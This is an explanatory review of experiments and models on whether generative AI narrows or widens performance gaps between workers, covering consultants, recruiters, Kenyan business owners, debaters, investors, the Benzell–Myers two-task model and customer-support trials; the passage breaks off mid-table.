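The consultants who made errors seem to have relied too much on GPT-4. Random assignment made the groups alike, so many of those who were wrong with GPT-4 would have been right on their own. Several told BCG that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing. The consultants using GPT-4 also finished 18% to 30% sooner, which suggests that they did less of the analysis themselves.

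One explanation, already proposed in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), is that people make less effort when they expect the AI to be right. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a worker, and checking always reveals the correct answer but takes effort that reduces this value by 0.2. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A worker whose AI is right 75% of the time checks everything and makes no mistakes, while one whose AI is right 85% of the time checks nothing and is wrong in 15% of cases. The better AI therefore leads to worse decisions, although a perfect AI would lead to no mistakes.

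To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others saw recommendations from predictive software, not generative AI, and knew whether theirs was right in about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of cases. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, and the results cover the remaining 32.

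| | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| AI right in 75% of cases | 75.4% | 30 |
| AI right in 85% of cases | 74.4% | 19 |
| AI right in over 99% of cases | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool scored 75.4% and those with the 85% tool scored 74.4%, a difference that could easily be chance, although HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" because the group with the weaker tool did better. A second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, favoured the weaker tool more clearly, but only at the edge of statistical significance. There is much firmer evidence that recruiters with the weaker tool spent longer on each application. Those with the 85% tool spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the gap arose because the weaker tool made people take more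 care than usual, not because the better one made them take noticeably less.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% tool would have done far better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy to 74.4%. Those with the nearly perfect tool still got about 15% of their decisions wrong. Their main mistake was rejecting good advice, the opposite of over-reliance. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The descriptions of the tools differed slightly, such as "very well" instead of "well" for past performance, and this wording could have affected the recruiters as much as the percentages did.

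The theory assumes that a person who makes an effort will find the right answer. This was mostly untrue of the recruiters. The tool was 85% accurate, they were less accurate alone, and they would have done better to follow it. But 84% of the consultants solved their problem unaided, while GPT-4's straightforward answer was wrong. Over-reliance did more damage among the consultants because they were more likely than the tool to answer the question correctly.

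### Whether stronger consultants resisted the error

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* does not report how much GPT-4 lowered accuracy at each level of skill or experience, so we can't tell whether stronger consultants were better at resisting its wrong answer. Consultants who had solved the baseline problem were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the main one, and those with a year or less at BCG were about 12 points less likely to. But these figures average over consultants with and without AI, so they show only that stronger and more experienced consultants were right more often in general. They don't show whether a firm could avoid such errors by giving the risky work to its best people.

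Candelon and colleagues write that performance fell by 17% even among the consultants with the best baseline results, and that GPT-4's effects, good and bad, tended to be larger for those with weaker baseline results. This suggests that skill gave only a little protection. But they give no margin of error, and the 17% may compare people with their own baseline, as the figures for the product task do. On a problem with a right or wrong answer, people who were right the first time can only do as well or worse the second time, so some would have done worse even without AI.

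Dell'Acqua's results for recruiters are inconclusive. More experienced recruiters seemed to benefit more from the 75% tool than less experienced ones did (3.1 points against 0.4), but less from the nearly perfect one (10.9 against 16.8). Dell'Acqua suggests that experienced people trust their own judgement more, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it is nearly always right. However, the groups were small, and both differences could be due to chance.

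All the consultants were early-career volunteers from a firm that accepts about 1% of applicants. Even the lower half would count as highly skilled almost anywhere else. Candelon and colleagues think the levelling could be stronger in a more mixed workforce, but the experiment cannot test that. It also cannot show how GPT-4's wrong answer would have affected less capable staff. Fewer of them would have solved the Kleding problem alone, so fewer could have been led from a right answer to a wrong one, but they might also have been less likely to notice that the interviews contradicted the spreadsheet.

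## 2023–2025: studies in which strong performers gained and weak ones did not

Many of the small-business owners in a 2023 experiment in Kenya were already struggling, unlike the BCG consultants, and AI seems to have made those owners' results worse. Smaller studies of student debaters and of investors found that AI helped the stronger participants most. In February 2025 The Economist predicted that AI would widen the gap between the best workers and the rest, but it relied partly on a paper whose data MIT has since said it has no confidence in.

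### Kenyan business owners with a GPT-4 adviser

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Some sold fast food or clothes, kept chickens or ran internet cafés. A random 322 received an AI assistant over WhatsApp, and the other 318 received standard business-training guides as a placebo. Only one owner mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business.

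The assistant ran on GPT-4, with instructions to advise Kenyan entrepreneurs who had little money. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about any suggestion. The owners chose what to ask and which advice to follow, whereas participants in the writing and consulting experiments had fixed tasks. The researchers warned the owners that some advice might be wrong. About 85% of the owners with the assistant used it at least once, typically sending about nine messages.

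Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the assistant arrived and four over the two months afterwards. Otis and colleagues combined the weekly and monthly figures into one index and split the owners by whether they scored above or below the median before the assistant arrived. The table shows the effect of access to the assistant. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

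| | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | +3% to +4% |
| Lower half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Upper half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |
| Upper half minus lower half | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | |

The average effect is too small to distinguish from zero, but it combines a loss among the lower-performing half of owners with a probable gain among the upper half. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in the version published in *Management Science*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and the possible gain at over 15%. By these estimates, the gap between the halves widened in both absolute and relative terms, and the relative gap grew by roughly a quarter. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because Otis and colleagues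 compared each half with similar owners who did not have the assistant.

Otis and colleagues also registered the split by past performance in advance, on 21 August 2023, about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first survey after the launch. They registered splits by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT too, and neither showed a clear difference. In an appendix, they correct for the number of tests they ran, and the loss in the lower half and the difference between the halves remain statistically significant. The gain in the upper half does not reach the usual threshold with or without the correction.

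The evidence is stronger for the absolute gap than for the relative one. The results were weakest on a nearly logarithmic scale, which compares percentage changes. Otis and colleagues consider that scale unsuitable here because it gives too much weight to owners who earn almost nothing. Revenue and profit reflect the size of a business as well as its owner's skill, so the upper half probably includes some owners who simply started with more money.

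The experiment also does not compare AI with no AI. About 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and those in the control group could continue to. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states that 80% had never used any such tool, which contradicts their appendix. The assistant's effect on people who use no other AI could be larger or smaller.

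### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues think the weaker and stronger owners received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Both groups got generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising, as well as more specific ones. Weaker owners tended to follow the generic advice, which lowered their margins or raised their costs without bringing in enough new business. Stronger owners found ideas that suited them. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, and another introduced a new detergent at a car wash and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

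Reasonable evidence suggests that owners in the upper and lower halves received similar advice. The two groups sent about the same number of messages, on similar topics, and received replies of almost equal length. Otis and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's questions which half the owner was in. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and did no better with the assistant's replies. But a model can miss differences that matter to a business, especially when trained on fewer than 300 owners.

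Owners' survey answers about how they had changed their businesses suggest that stronger and weaker owners made different choices. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. It had no such effect on stronger owners. Stronger owners with the assistant used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which the researchers take as a sign of tailored changes. They were also about 10 percentage points more likely to mention AI, which weaker owners hardly mentioned.

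These figures do not show that discounts and advertising caused the losses. Among stronger owners without the assistant, 55% mentioned them, so the assistant only brought weaker owners up to about that rate. Such measures may raise profits only for businesses that already attract customers, or they may cost money at once and bring in customers after the two months that the surveys covered. The working paper does not test whether the owners who cut prices or advertised were the ones whose profits fell.

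The researchers also arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and it was not their first. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. One weaker owner was close to bankruptcy because demand had collapsed, while stronger owners more often asked how to expand. The difference in difficulty between the weaker and stronger halves of owners was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations, and could have been due to chance, though it was clearer when the researchers counted each message separately. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, notes how much the interpretation changed between versions.

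Hard problems alone would explain why the assistant failed to help, but not why it did harm. To be harmed, owners must also have spent money or given up income on remedies that did not work, as the February draft suggests some did. A shortage of money could have produced the same pattern even if owners in both halves had equally good judgement, because an owner with no savings can offer a discount but cannot buy a solar panel to get through power cuts.

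The assistant's design may also matter. It gave the owner a list to choose from, which suits people who can tell good ideas from bad. Klinger, who works on AI advisers for small firms, reports that Otis tested a differently designed assistant on similar people and got quite different results. David Holtz, another of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice well.

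In most organisations, someone already has part of that role. A junior employee who wants to cut prices usually needs a manager's approval, whereas the Kenyan owners answered to nobody. The experiment is therefore more relevant to employees who make their own decisions, such as branch managers, than to those whose superiors decide how their work is used.

### Student debaters

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports a smaller experiment from March and April 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. In it, 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities debated economic policy one-on-one. Everyone debated once without AI. A random half then had 20 minutes of training and could use ChatGPT to prepare for the remaining debates, while the others could use only the ordinary internet. Three experienced judges, who knew nothing about the experiment, scored each speaker out of 50.

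ChatGPT raised scores by about 2% on average, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Students with merit scholarships scored 11.8% higher with it, compared with 1.5% for the others. The scholarship students seem to have been better at selecting and using what ChatGPT gave them. Judges gave them higher marks for credible evidence, rhetoric, rebuttal and strength of argument, while the other students improved only in how clearly they presented their position.

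Roldán-Monés argues that weaker people gain most when they can copy the AI's answer, and that stronger people gain most when they cannot, as in a live debate. This explanation is plausible, but these debates did not test it well. Speakers were allowed to read from a screen, so a student could have read out ChatGPT's text for the three-minute opening. Only the two-minute reply required students to respond to an opponent.

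The comparison by scholarship is also fragile. Only about 21 students had scholarships, roughly nine with ChatGPT and twelve without. The twelve scored no better than students without scholarships and won less often, so a few poor performances among them could account for much of the apparent gain. Because scholarship holders were no better at debating to begin with, ChatGPT would have opened a new gap rather than widened an existing one. The difference between the groups is only weakly significant after adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics.

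A second comparison is more convincing because it sorts students by their scores in the first debate. The top half gained 2.4 points from ChatGPT and the bottom half gained nothing, so the absolute gap widened. (Elsewhere in the paper the top half's gain is 5.2%, which would be only about 1.5 points.) Roldan Mones (2023) had registered the trial, as *The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates*, to test whether ChatGPT would reduce inequality in debating skills.

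### Investors reading company results

The third study used a newer model, GPT-4o. A December 2024 paper by Alex Kim and four colleagues tested whether AI summaries help people understand earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. The study covered calls by 200 companies between 2010 and 2022. Some participants read the transcripts, and others read summaries written for their level of financial knowledge. LeCompte reports in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* that the summaries made forecasts of the next year's earnings 18% more accurate among sophisticated participants and 7% more accurate among unsophisticated ones.

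Participants also divided an imaginary $1,000 between investments. *The Economist* article *Ascension, for some* (2025) reports that the summaries raised returns by nearly 10% for sophisticated investors and 2% for the others. Sophisticated investors gained more because they better understood what the information implied, and so made better use of details such as research spending, share repurchases and operating profit. Less sophisticated investors also gained, so this study supports the claim that AI helps stronger people more, but not that it fails to help weaker people or harms them.

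### A materials-science paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about an AI tool that proposed new materials to scientists at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. He claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder. The best scientists supposedly almost doubled their output, while the bottom third gained next to nothing. He attributed the gap to the best scientists' ability to tell which of the tool's suggestions were worth pursuing.

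*The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the paper, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. Gizmodo's *MIT Backs Away From Paper Claiming Scientists Make More Discoveries with AI* reports that it had impressed a Nobel Prize winner in economics. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and researchers on AI and science were discussing it extensively before any journal had published it.

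MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said that the paper's author was no longer at the university. Citing student privacy, MIT did not publish the findings of its internal review. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had acknowledged in a footnote, had raised concerns with MIT and now said that nobody should rely on the results. The paper's figures are therefore not evidence for or against AI widening gaps at work.

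### The Economist's verdict, and the evidence behind it

Before MIT's announcement, the paper had helped to change opinion about who gains from AI. The Economist's article about investors and other workers, also published as *How AI will divide the best from the rest* (2025), argued that early research had shown weaker workers gaining most, but that newer studies of complex work showed the opposite, and that AI would probably widen divides in the workforce. The article came out on 13 February 2025, three months before MIT disowned the data, although *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) dates it to June.

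The article based this shift on three studies: Toner-Rodgers's, the Kenyan experiment and the investment study. It reported the Kenyan owners' 15% gain as a fact, although the data are also compatible with no gain. Including the debating experiment, which the article did not mention, would have brought the number of usable studies back to three. None of these usable studies followed employees doing their normal jobs.

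The contrast between early and newer research was also misleading, because it reflected when the papers were published more than when the experiments took place. The debates took place in spring 2023 and used the same version of ChatGPT that had narrowed the gap in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment. The Kenyan project began that May, the same month BCG's consultants started using GPT-4. Only the investment study used a later model. The different results must therefore come mainly from the tasks, the people or chance, and they give little reason to expect newer models to favour strong performers.

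Task complexity does not fully explain why AI narrowed gaps in some studies and widened them in others, either. *The Economist* itself cited an experiment in which AI helped the least talented law students most with legal work such as drafting contracts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) examined four randomised trials on complex tasks and found some evidence that gaps narrowed and some that they persisted or grew, particularly in ambiguous work that called for judgement.

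As late as October 2025, Benzell and Myers listed seven studies in which generative AI had reduced inequality between workers and three in which it had increased it. The seven included studies of writing, customer support, legal work and taxi driving, and the three covered entrepreneurs, debaters and investors. The evidence was weak in two of the seven, the consulting experiment and the Copilot trials, so the count overstates the case for narrowing. But it does not support a general prediction of widening.

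In all three studies that found widening gaps, people had to interpret the AI's output and decide what to do with it, rather than hand it in as finished work. This fits the idea that people with better judgement gain more from AI, though researchers proposed that idea largely to explain these same results. As of February 2025, the evidence showed that AI could widen gaps under such conditions and, in Kenya, that it could harm people who were already doing badly. It did not show that this would be the usual outcome at work.

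## 2025: a model of why the same tool can narrow one gap and widen another

The Economist put the mixed results down to how complex the work was. In October 2025 the economists Seth Benzell and Kyle Myers offered a different explanation. In their mathematical model, whether the tool narrows or widens a gap depends on whether it is better than each worker at the task it takes over, and whether people who are good at one part of the job are also good at the rest. The general level of skill in the workforce doesn't matter.

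### A job made of two tasks

Suppose an analyst has to find the relevant facts (task 1) and draw a conclusion from them (task 2). The analyst's output is then

Y = (α₁L₁^ρ + α₂L₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, and L₁ and L₂ are the analyst's skill at each task. The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1 and set how much each task counts. Benzell and Myers set both at one half. The exponent ρ (rho), which is never above 1, sets how far skill at one task can make up for weakness at the other. For someone with skills of 4 and 9, a ρ of 1 makes output the simple average, 6.5. As ρ falls, the weaker skill limits output more, until output is hardly above 4. The examples below use the case in which ρ approaches 0, where output is the square root of the two skills multiplied together, here √(4 × 9) = 6.

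A tool has its own level on the same scale. Workers hand a task to the tool only if it is better at that task than they are, and its level then replaces their skill in the formula. Otherwise they ignore it and nothing changes.

The model also assumes that workers put a fixed amount of effort into each task. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, instead let workers spend the time a machine saves them on their remaining tasks, so automating one task changes the gain from automating another. Benzell and Myers expect that such a change to their model would alter the size of the gaps but not the pattern of falls and rises.

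### A gap that falls and then rises

For example, a strong analyst might have skills of 4 and 9, and a weak one skills of 1 and 2.25. Without AI, the strong analyst produces 6 and the weak one 1.5. The table shows what happens as a tool for finding facts improves.

| Tool for task 1 | Strong analyst | Weak analyst | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Level 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
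| Level 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Level 16 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

At level 4 the tool is no better than the strong analyst at finding facts, so only the weak one gains, and both gaps narrow. Above level 4 both analysts use it, so they differ only in how well they draw conclusions. Output is the product of the two skills, so better facts add more to the output of the analyst who draws better conclusions. The absolute gap therefore grows again, and at level 16 it is wider than it was without AI. The relative gap stays at 2 because each improvement raises both outputs by the same percentage.

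An employer who ran a trial at level 4 would see the tool narrow the gap, but would be wrong to expect a better version to narrow it further. An employer who went straight from no AI to level 16 would see the gap widen in absolute terms but narrow in relative terms.

The absolute gap grows again only if weakness at one task limits the value of the other. With a ρ of 1, a level-4 tool reduces the gap between these two analysts from about 4.9 to 3.4, and the gap stays at 3.4 however good the tool becomes.

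### When the weaker worker is better at one task

The strong analyst above is better at both tasks, so the skills are positively correlated. In another example, the strong analyst is good at finding facts (4) but bad at drawing conclusions (1), and produces 2. The weak analyst is unchanged and still produces 1.5, but is now the better of the two at drawing conclusions, so the skills are negatively correlated.

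Suppose both pairs do the same job and get the same level-9 tool for drawing conclusions. In the original pair, the weak analyst rises from 1.5 to 3 and the strong one stays at 6, so the absolute gap narrows from 4.5 to 3. In the new pair, the weak analyst also rises from 1.5 to 3, but the strong one rises from 2 to 6, so the gap widens from 0.5 to 3.

A tool for finding facts would reverse the ranking in the new pair. The weak analyst catches up when the tool reaches about level 1.8, and at level 4 produces 3 to the other's 2. At about level 2.8 the difference is 0.5, just as it was without AI, but the other analyst is now ahead. A researcher who compared only the size of the gap before and after would conclude that nothing had changed, which is why Benzell and Myers recommend following individual workers over time. (They use "relative inequality" for the initially strong worker's output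 minus the weak worker's, which turns negative when the ranking reverses, not for a ratio.)

Positive correlation seems to be more common for the skills that office work requires. In the research Benzell and Myers review, the correlation between mathematical and verbal skills is about 0.7, and between cognitive and social skills it ranges from 0.1 to 0.7, while social and manual skills are negatively correlated. Benzell and Myers also analysed the scores of 1,618 employed Americans on the SAT, a university admissions test. Maths and verbal scores had a correlation of 0.61 overall and were positively correlated in every industry and occupation, though less strongly in some, such as legal services.

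If workers who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and the tool outperforms the worst workers but not the best, the model implies that the gap narrows. Benzell and Myers suggest that this helps explain why most experiments have found a narrower gap. But school test scores are a crude guide to skill at particular tasks. A lawyer with high marks in both maths and English may still be much better at drafting contracts than at negotiating them.

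### Automating both tasks

If the original two analysts have tools for both tasks, and both tools are at level 4, the weak analyst uses both and produces 4, while the strong one still produces 6. The absolute gap is 2, compared with 3 when only the tool for finding facts was available. If both tools are at level 9, each analyst produces 9 and the gap disappears. Improving only one tool to level 16 widened the gap to 6, so it matters for equality that the tools improve together.

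The gap disappears only because the job has no other tasks. Most jobs include something that no tool does, such as winning a client's trust. People would still differ in how well they do this, and better tools for the other tasks could magnify the difference, just as better fact-finding magnified the difference in drawing conclusions.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) uses another model to explain why the gap narrowed in customer support. The model assumes that strong and weak staff are equally good at deciding what to do, and better at it than the AI, so they differ only in how well they do the rest of the job. If the AI is clearly better than the weaker person at the rest, the gap can shrink a lot. The assumption is convenient because it rules out differences in deciding what to do, which would otherwise remain.

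### Handing the wrong task to the tool

In Benzell and Myers's model, AI can never make anyone's work worse, because people ignore any tool that is worse than they are. They acknowledge that this conflicts with evidence that some of the BCG consultants and Kenyan business owners did worse with AI. The following illustration, which is not one of their results, drops the assumption that people ignore worse tools.

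Suppose both original analysts overestimate a level-2 tool and let it draw their conclusions. The weak analyst's output falls from 1.5 to 1.41, a loss of 6%. The strong analyst's output falls from 6 to 2.83, a loss of more than half, because that analyst gives up far more skill. Both gaps narrow, so a report that gave only the gaps would miss that the tool lowered both analysts' output.

If the strong analyst notices that the tool is bad and ignores it, only the weak one does worse, and the absolute gap widens slightly, from 4.5 to 4.59. A bad tool's effect on the gap therefore depends on whether people who are good at the job are also good at recognising bad output. The results from Kenya, where weaker owners did worse and stronger ones did not, suggest that they sometimes are.

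People do misjudge AI in ways that could lead to such mistakes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed by task. For every extra 10 points of accuracy people credited the AI with at the end of one task, they expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. They then revised that expectation only about half as fast as the evidence warranted. An analyst impressed by a tool's facts may therefore trust its conclusions for too long. The experiment did not test whether better performers avoid this.

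People can also make the opposite mistake and interfere with the work of a tool that is better than they are. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 language models. On self-contained analysis and writing tasks, people without AI scored 3.52 out of 7 on average. The best models scored above 6 on their own, but people using AI averaged about 4.35 however good their model was. Those with the best models could have submitted the model's answer unchanged, and had a reason to, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. In Benzell and Myers's terms, they kept work they should have delegated.

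Delegating a task to AI can still make sense when you do it better yourself. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model jobs as sequences of steps and show that it can be cheapest to let AI do several steps in a row, including one that a person does better. A worker who seems to rely on AI too much at one step may therefore be saving the firm money overall.

### The O-ring idea, and who works together

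The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because the temperature at launch caused one of its thousands of components, the O-ring seals, to malfunction. Kremer (1993) argues in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* that in much ordinary production, a mistake in any one task can also ruin the whole product. He measures each worker's quality as the average share of the product's value that survives their task, and multiplies these shares together. If ten people each have a quality of 0.9, the product keeps only 35% of its full value. Hiring more people does not make up for low quality, so two mediocre copywriters cannot replace one good one.

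In such a firm, one careless user of AI can outweigh everyone else's improvement. Say AI raises nine of the ten people to 0.95, but the tenth passes on the AI's errors and falls to 0.5. Average quality rises from 0.9 to 0.905, but the product now keeps only about 32% of its value. The risk is smaller when pieces of work are separate, because one bad customer-support chat does not spoil the others.

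Multiplication also affects whom firms hire. Replacing a worker of quality 0.5 with one of 0.95 adds 28% of the product's full value if the nine other workers are each at 0.95, but only 6% if they are each at 0.8. Firms with good workers can therefore pay more for other good workers, and Kremer shows that workers of similar quality end up in the same firms.

Benzell and Myers combine this idea with their two tasks. One firm might hire three analysts whose skills at tasks 1 and 2 are 4 and 9, 6 and 6, and 9 and 4, and who each produce 6. A less selective firm might hire three people with skills of 1 and 2.25, 1.5 and 1.5, and 2.25 and 1, who each produce 1.5. Across all six people, those who are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Within each firm, those who are better at one task are worse at the other, because otherwise they would produce more than their colleagues and work at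 a more selective firm. A level-9 tool for task 1 would raise the output of the first firm's 4-and-9 analyst from 6 to 9 and leave the 9-and-4 analyst at 6, creating a gap between two people whose output had been equal.

Under their assumptions, the correlation of skills inside a firm is

−exp(−σ²(1 − r)/2)

where r is the correlation in the whole population and σ measures how widely skills vary (on a logarithmic scale). The result is always negative. With an r of 0.6 and a σ of 0.5, for instance, it is about −0.95. But the derivation requires perfect sorting, which would leave everyone in a firm with the same output and no gap for AI to change. Real firms employ stronger and weaker people, so their sorting is imperfect. If hiring were random, the correlation inside a firm would match the one in the population. Nobody can tell from theory alone which sign it has in a particular firm.

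### How well the model fits ten studies

The table shows the seven narrowing and three widening studies that Benzell and Myers list.

| Job | Design | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | Randomised trial | Narrowed |
| Legal work | Randomised trial | Narrowed |
| Software development | Randomised trial | Narrowed |
| Consulting | Randomised trial | Narrowed |
| Professional writing | Randomised trial | Narrowed |
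| Customer support | Natural experiment | Narrowed |
| Taxi driving | Natural experiment | Narrowed |
| Investment analysis | Randomised trial | Widened |
| Running a small business | Randomised trial | Widened |
| Debating | Randomised trial | Widened |

The taxi study fits the model best, though it does not concern generative AI. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues examined software that suggests routes where it predicts many customers. Only low-skilled drivers gained, which narrowed their gap with high-skilled drivers by 14%. The model implies this result for a tool that is better than weaker drivers at one task, finding customers, but no better than stronger drivers. The customer-support results look similar, since the top fifth of staff gained almost nothing.

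The three studies that found widening are harder to explain with Benzell and Myers's model. When the strong worker in the model is better at both tasks, AI can widen the absolute gap but can never push the relative gap above its starting point. That worker begins the same multiple ahead at each task, and AI can only reduce the multiple. But in the three studies, the stronger investors, business owners and debaters also gained more in percentage terms. The model could explain this only if they had been worse than the weaker participants at the task the AI took over. For the sophisticated investors, that task was reading long transcripts, which the AI summarised for them, and it is hard to believe they were worse at it than the less sophisticated investors.

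More likely, stronger people made better use of what the AI gave them. Benzell and Myers leave out differences in people's ability to use AI, though they call adding them an important extension. The model could treat this ability as another task, but its predictions would then depend heavily on who is good at that task.

Cruces and colleagues credit the model with making sense of the mixed findings. But Benzell and Myers already knew the findings when they built it, and they give no skill correlations for the people in any of the ten studies. Without such measurements, a narrower gap could mean that the tool outperformed only the weaker workers, and a wider absolute gap could mean that it outperformed everyone or that the skills were negatively correlated. Benzell and Myers say their model is not an "anything goes" model, because measurements of each worker's skills and the tool's level would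 determine its predictions. They ask future experimenters to collect these measurements.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Benzell and Myers also predict that as tools improve, the gap falls and then rises in many of the cases they study. The earlier of Merali's two experiments titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) comes closest to testing this. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 language models or to no AI, and split them by how quickly they had finished a first translation without help. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the slower half saved about 90 seconds per task and the faster half about 21. Better models therefore narrowed the absolute gap in time. But Merali fitted a single straight line to each half, which could not reveal a gap that fell and then rose, and the comparison covers only speed, not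 the quality of the translations.

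## 2026: newer trials of chat assistants, and what separates those who gain

Trials published since late 2025 have mostly found, like the early ones, that chat assistants help weaker performers more. Researchers also recorded how often people used the assistant, what they did with its answers and how well they knew their own limits, which helps explain who gains. Some of this evidence is much older than its publication date. The Alibaba paper, for example, dates from November 2026, but the trial took place in early 2024.

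### A business problem in Argentina

Cruces and colleagues ran an online experiment with GPT-4.1 in late 2025. It had 1,174 participants aged 25 to 45, of whom 520 had finished school but completed less than half of any further course, and 654 had gone further. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to find the cause in a short report with a chart and a table, then reply with a diagnosis and a solution. Good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

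The table shows the effect of access to the assistant. Scores are in standard deviations, and zero is the average for less educated people without access.

| | Less education | More education | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without access | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Score with access | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the root cause without access | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the root cause with access | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
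| Minutes taken without access | 10.7 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| Minutes taken with access | 9.7 | 8.9 | 0.8 |

Access to the assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap in scores between more and less educated people. The remaining gap of 0.139 could be due to chance, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.31. Less educated people with the assistant scored far higher than more educated people without it. More educated people did save slightly more time, but that difference could also be due to chance.

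OpenAI's GPT-5-mini graded the answers and, like GPT-4 in the BCG experiment, may have favoured prose by a related model. This is less of a worry here because two economics students graded a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had the assistant, and their grades had a correlation above 0.9 with the model's. Grading by models from Anthropic and Google also showed nearly the same narrowing. A third of the eligible people who started the experiment did not finish it, but dropout rates were similar with and without the assistant.

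People with more and less education used the assistant about equally. They sent nearly three messages on average and asked for help with about 61% of the parts of the task. In 64% of cases, they pasted a complete AI draft into their final answer. Less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to do this, while more educated people more often mixed the AI's text with their own and gave it more detailed instructions. Cruces and colleagues think these habits explain why a small gap remained. But the study did not assign the habits at random, so they may just reflect other abilities.

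### What people could do once the assistant was gone

Straight after the task, everyone explained the root cause in their own words and answered two multiple-choice questions, all without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who never had access. For more educated people the gain was 0.071, which could be chance. The gap between more and less educated people was 0.300 among those who had worked without the assistant and 0.200 among those who had worked with it, a difference that could easily be chance too. The evidence that AI narrowed the gap is therefore much clearer for finished work than for what people could explain afterwards.

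This is weak evidence about learning. The questions were about the problem people had just worked on, so a person could do well by remembering the AI's answer. The experiment did not test whether people could solve a new problem unaided.

Cruces and colleagues also divided the people with access by how much of the task they asked the AI to help with and how long they spent on it. These are the average scores on the questions without AI:

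| | Less time on the task | More time on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Less help from AI | −0.15 | 0.49 |
| More help from AI | 0.07 | 0.73 |

According to the paper's abstract, performance without AI was substantially higher "only when intensive AI use is combined with sustained effort", but the table does not support the word "only". People who spent more time scored about 0.65 higher whether they asked for much help or little, and people who asked for more help scored about 0.2 higher whether they spent much time or little. Effort mattered more than AI use, but people chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have been more careful to begin with.

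On the main task, by contrast, heavy users of AI did about equally well whether they took their time (1.88) or rushed (1.97). A manager who saw only the finished emails could not have told which employees understood the problem.

### Access and use at Alibaba

The assistant at Alibaba suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each customer chat, and the agent could send either with one click, edit it or ignore it. Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. It also slightly raised average customer ratings.

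The table gives Ni and colleagues' estimates for each fifth of agents. The effect of use is again the effect of going from no use to use in every chat.

| Earlier ratings | Chats in which agents used a suggestion | Time to identify problem: access | Time to identify problem: use | Rating: access | Rating: use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −6.4% | −15.5% | +0.81 | +2.14 |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | −10.4% | −30.4% | +0.19 | +0.64 |
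| Middle fifth | 21.9% | −10.9% | −37.0% | +0.08 | +0.32 |
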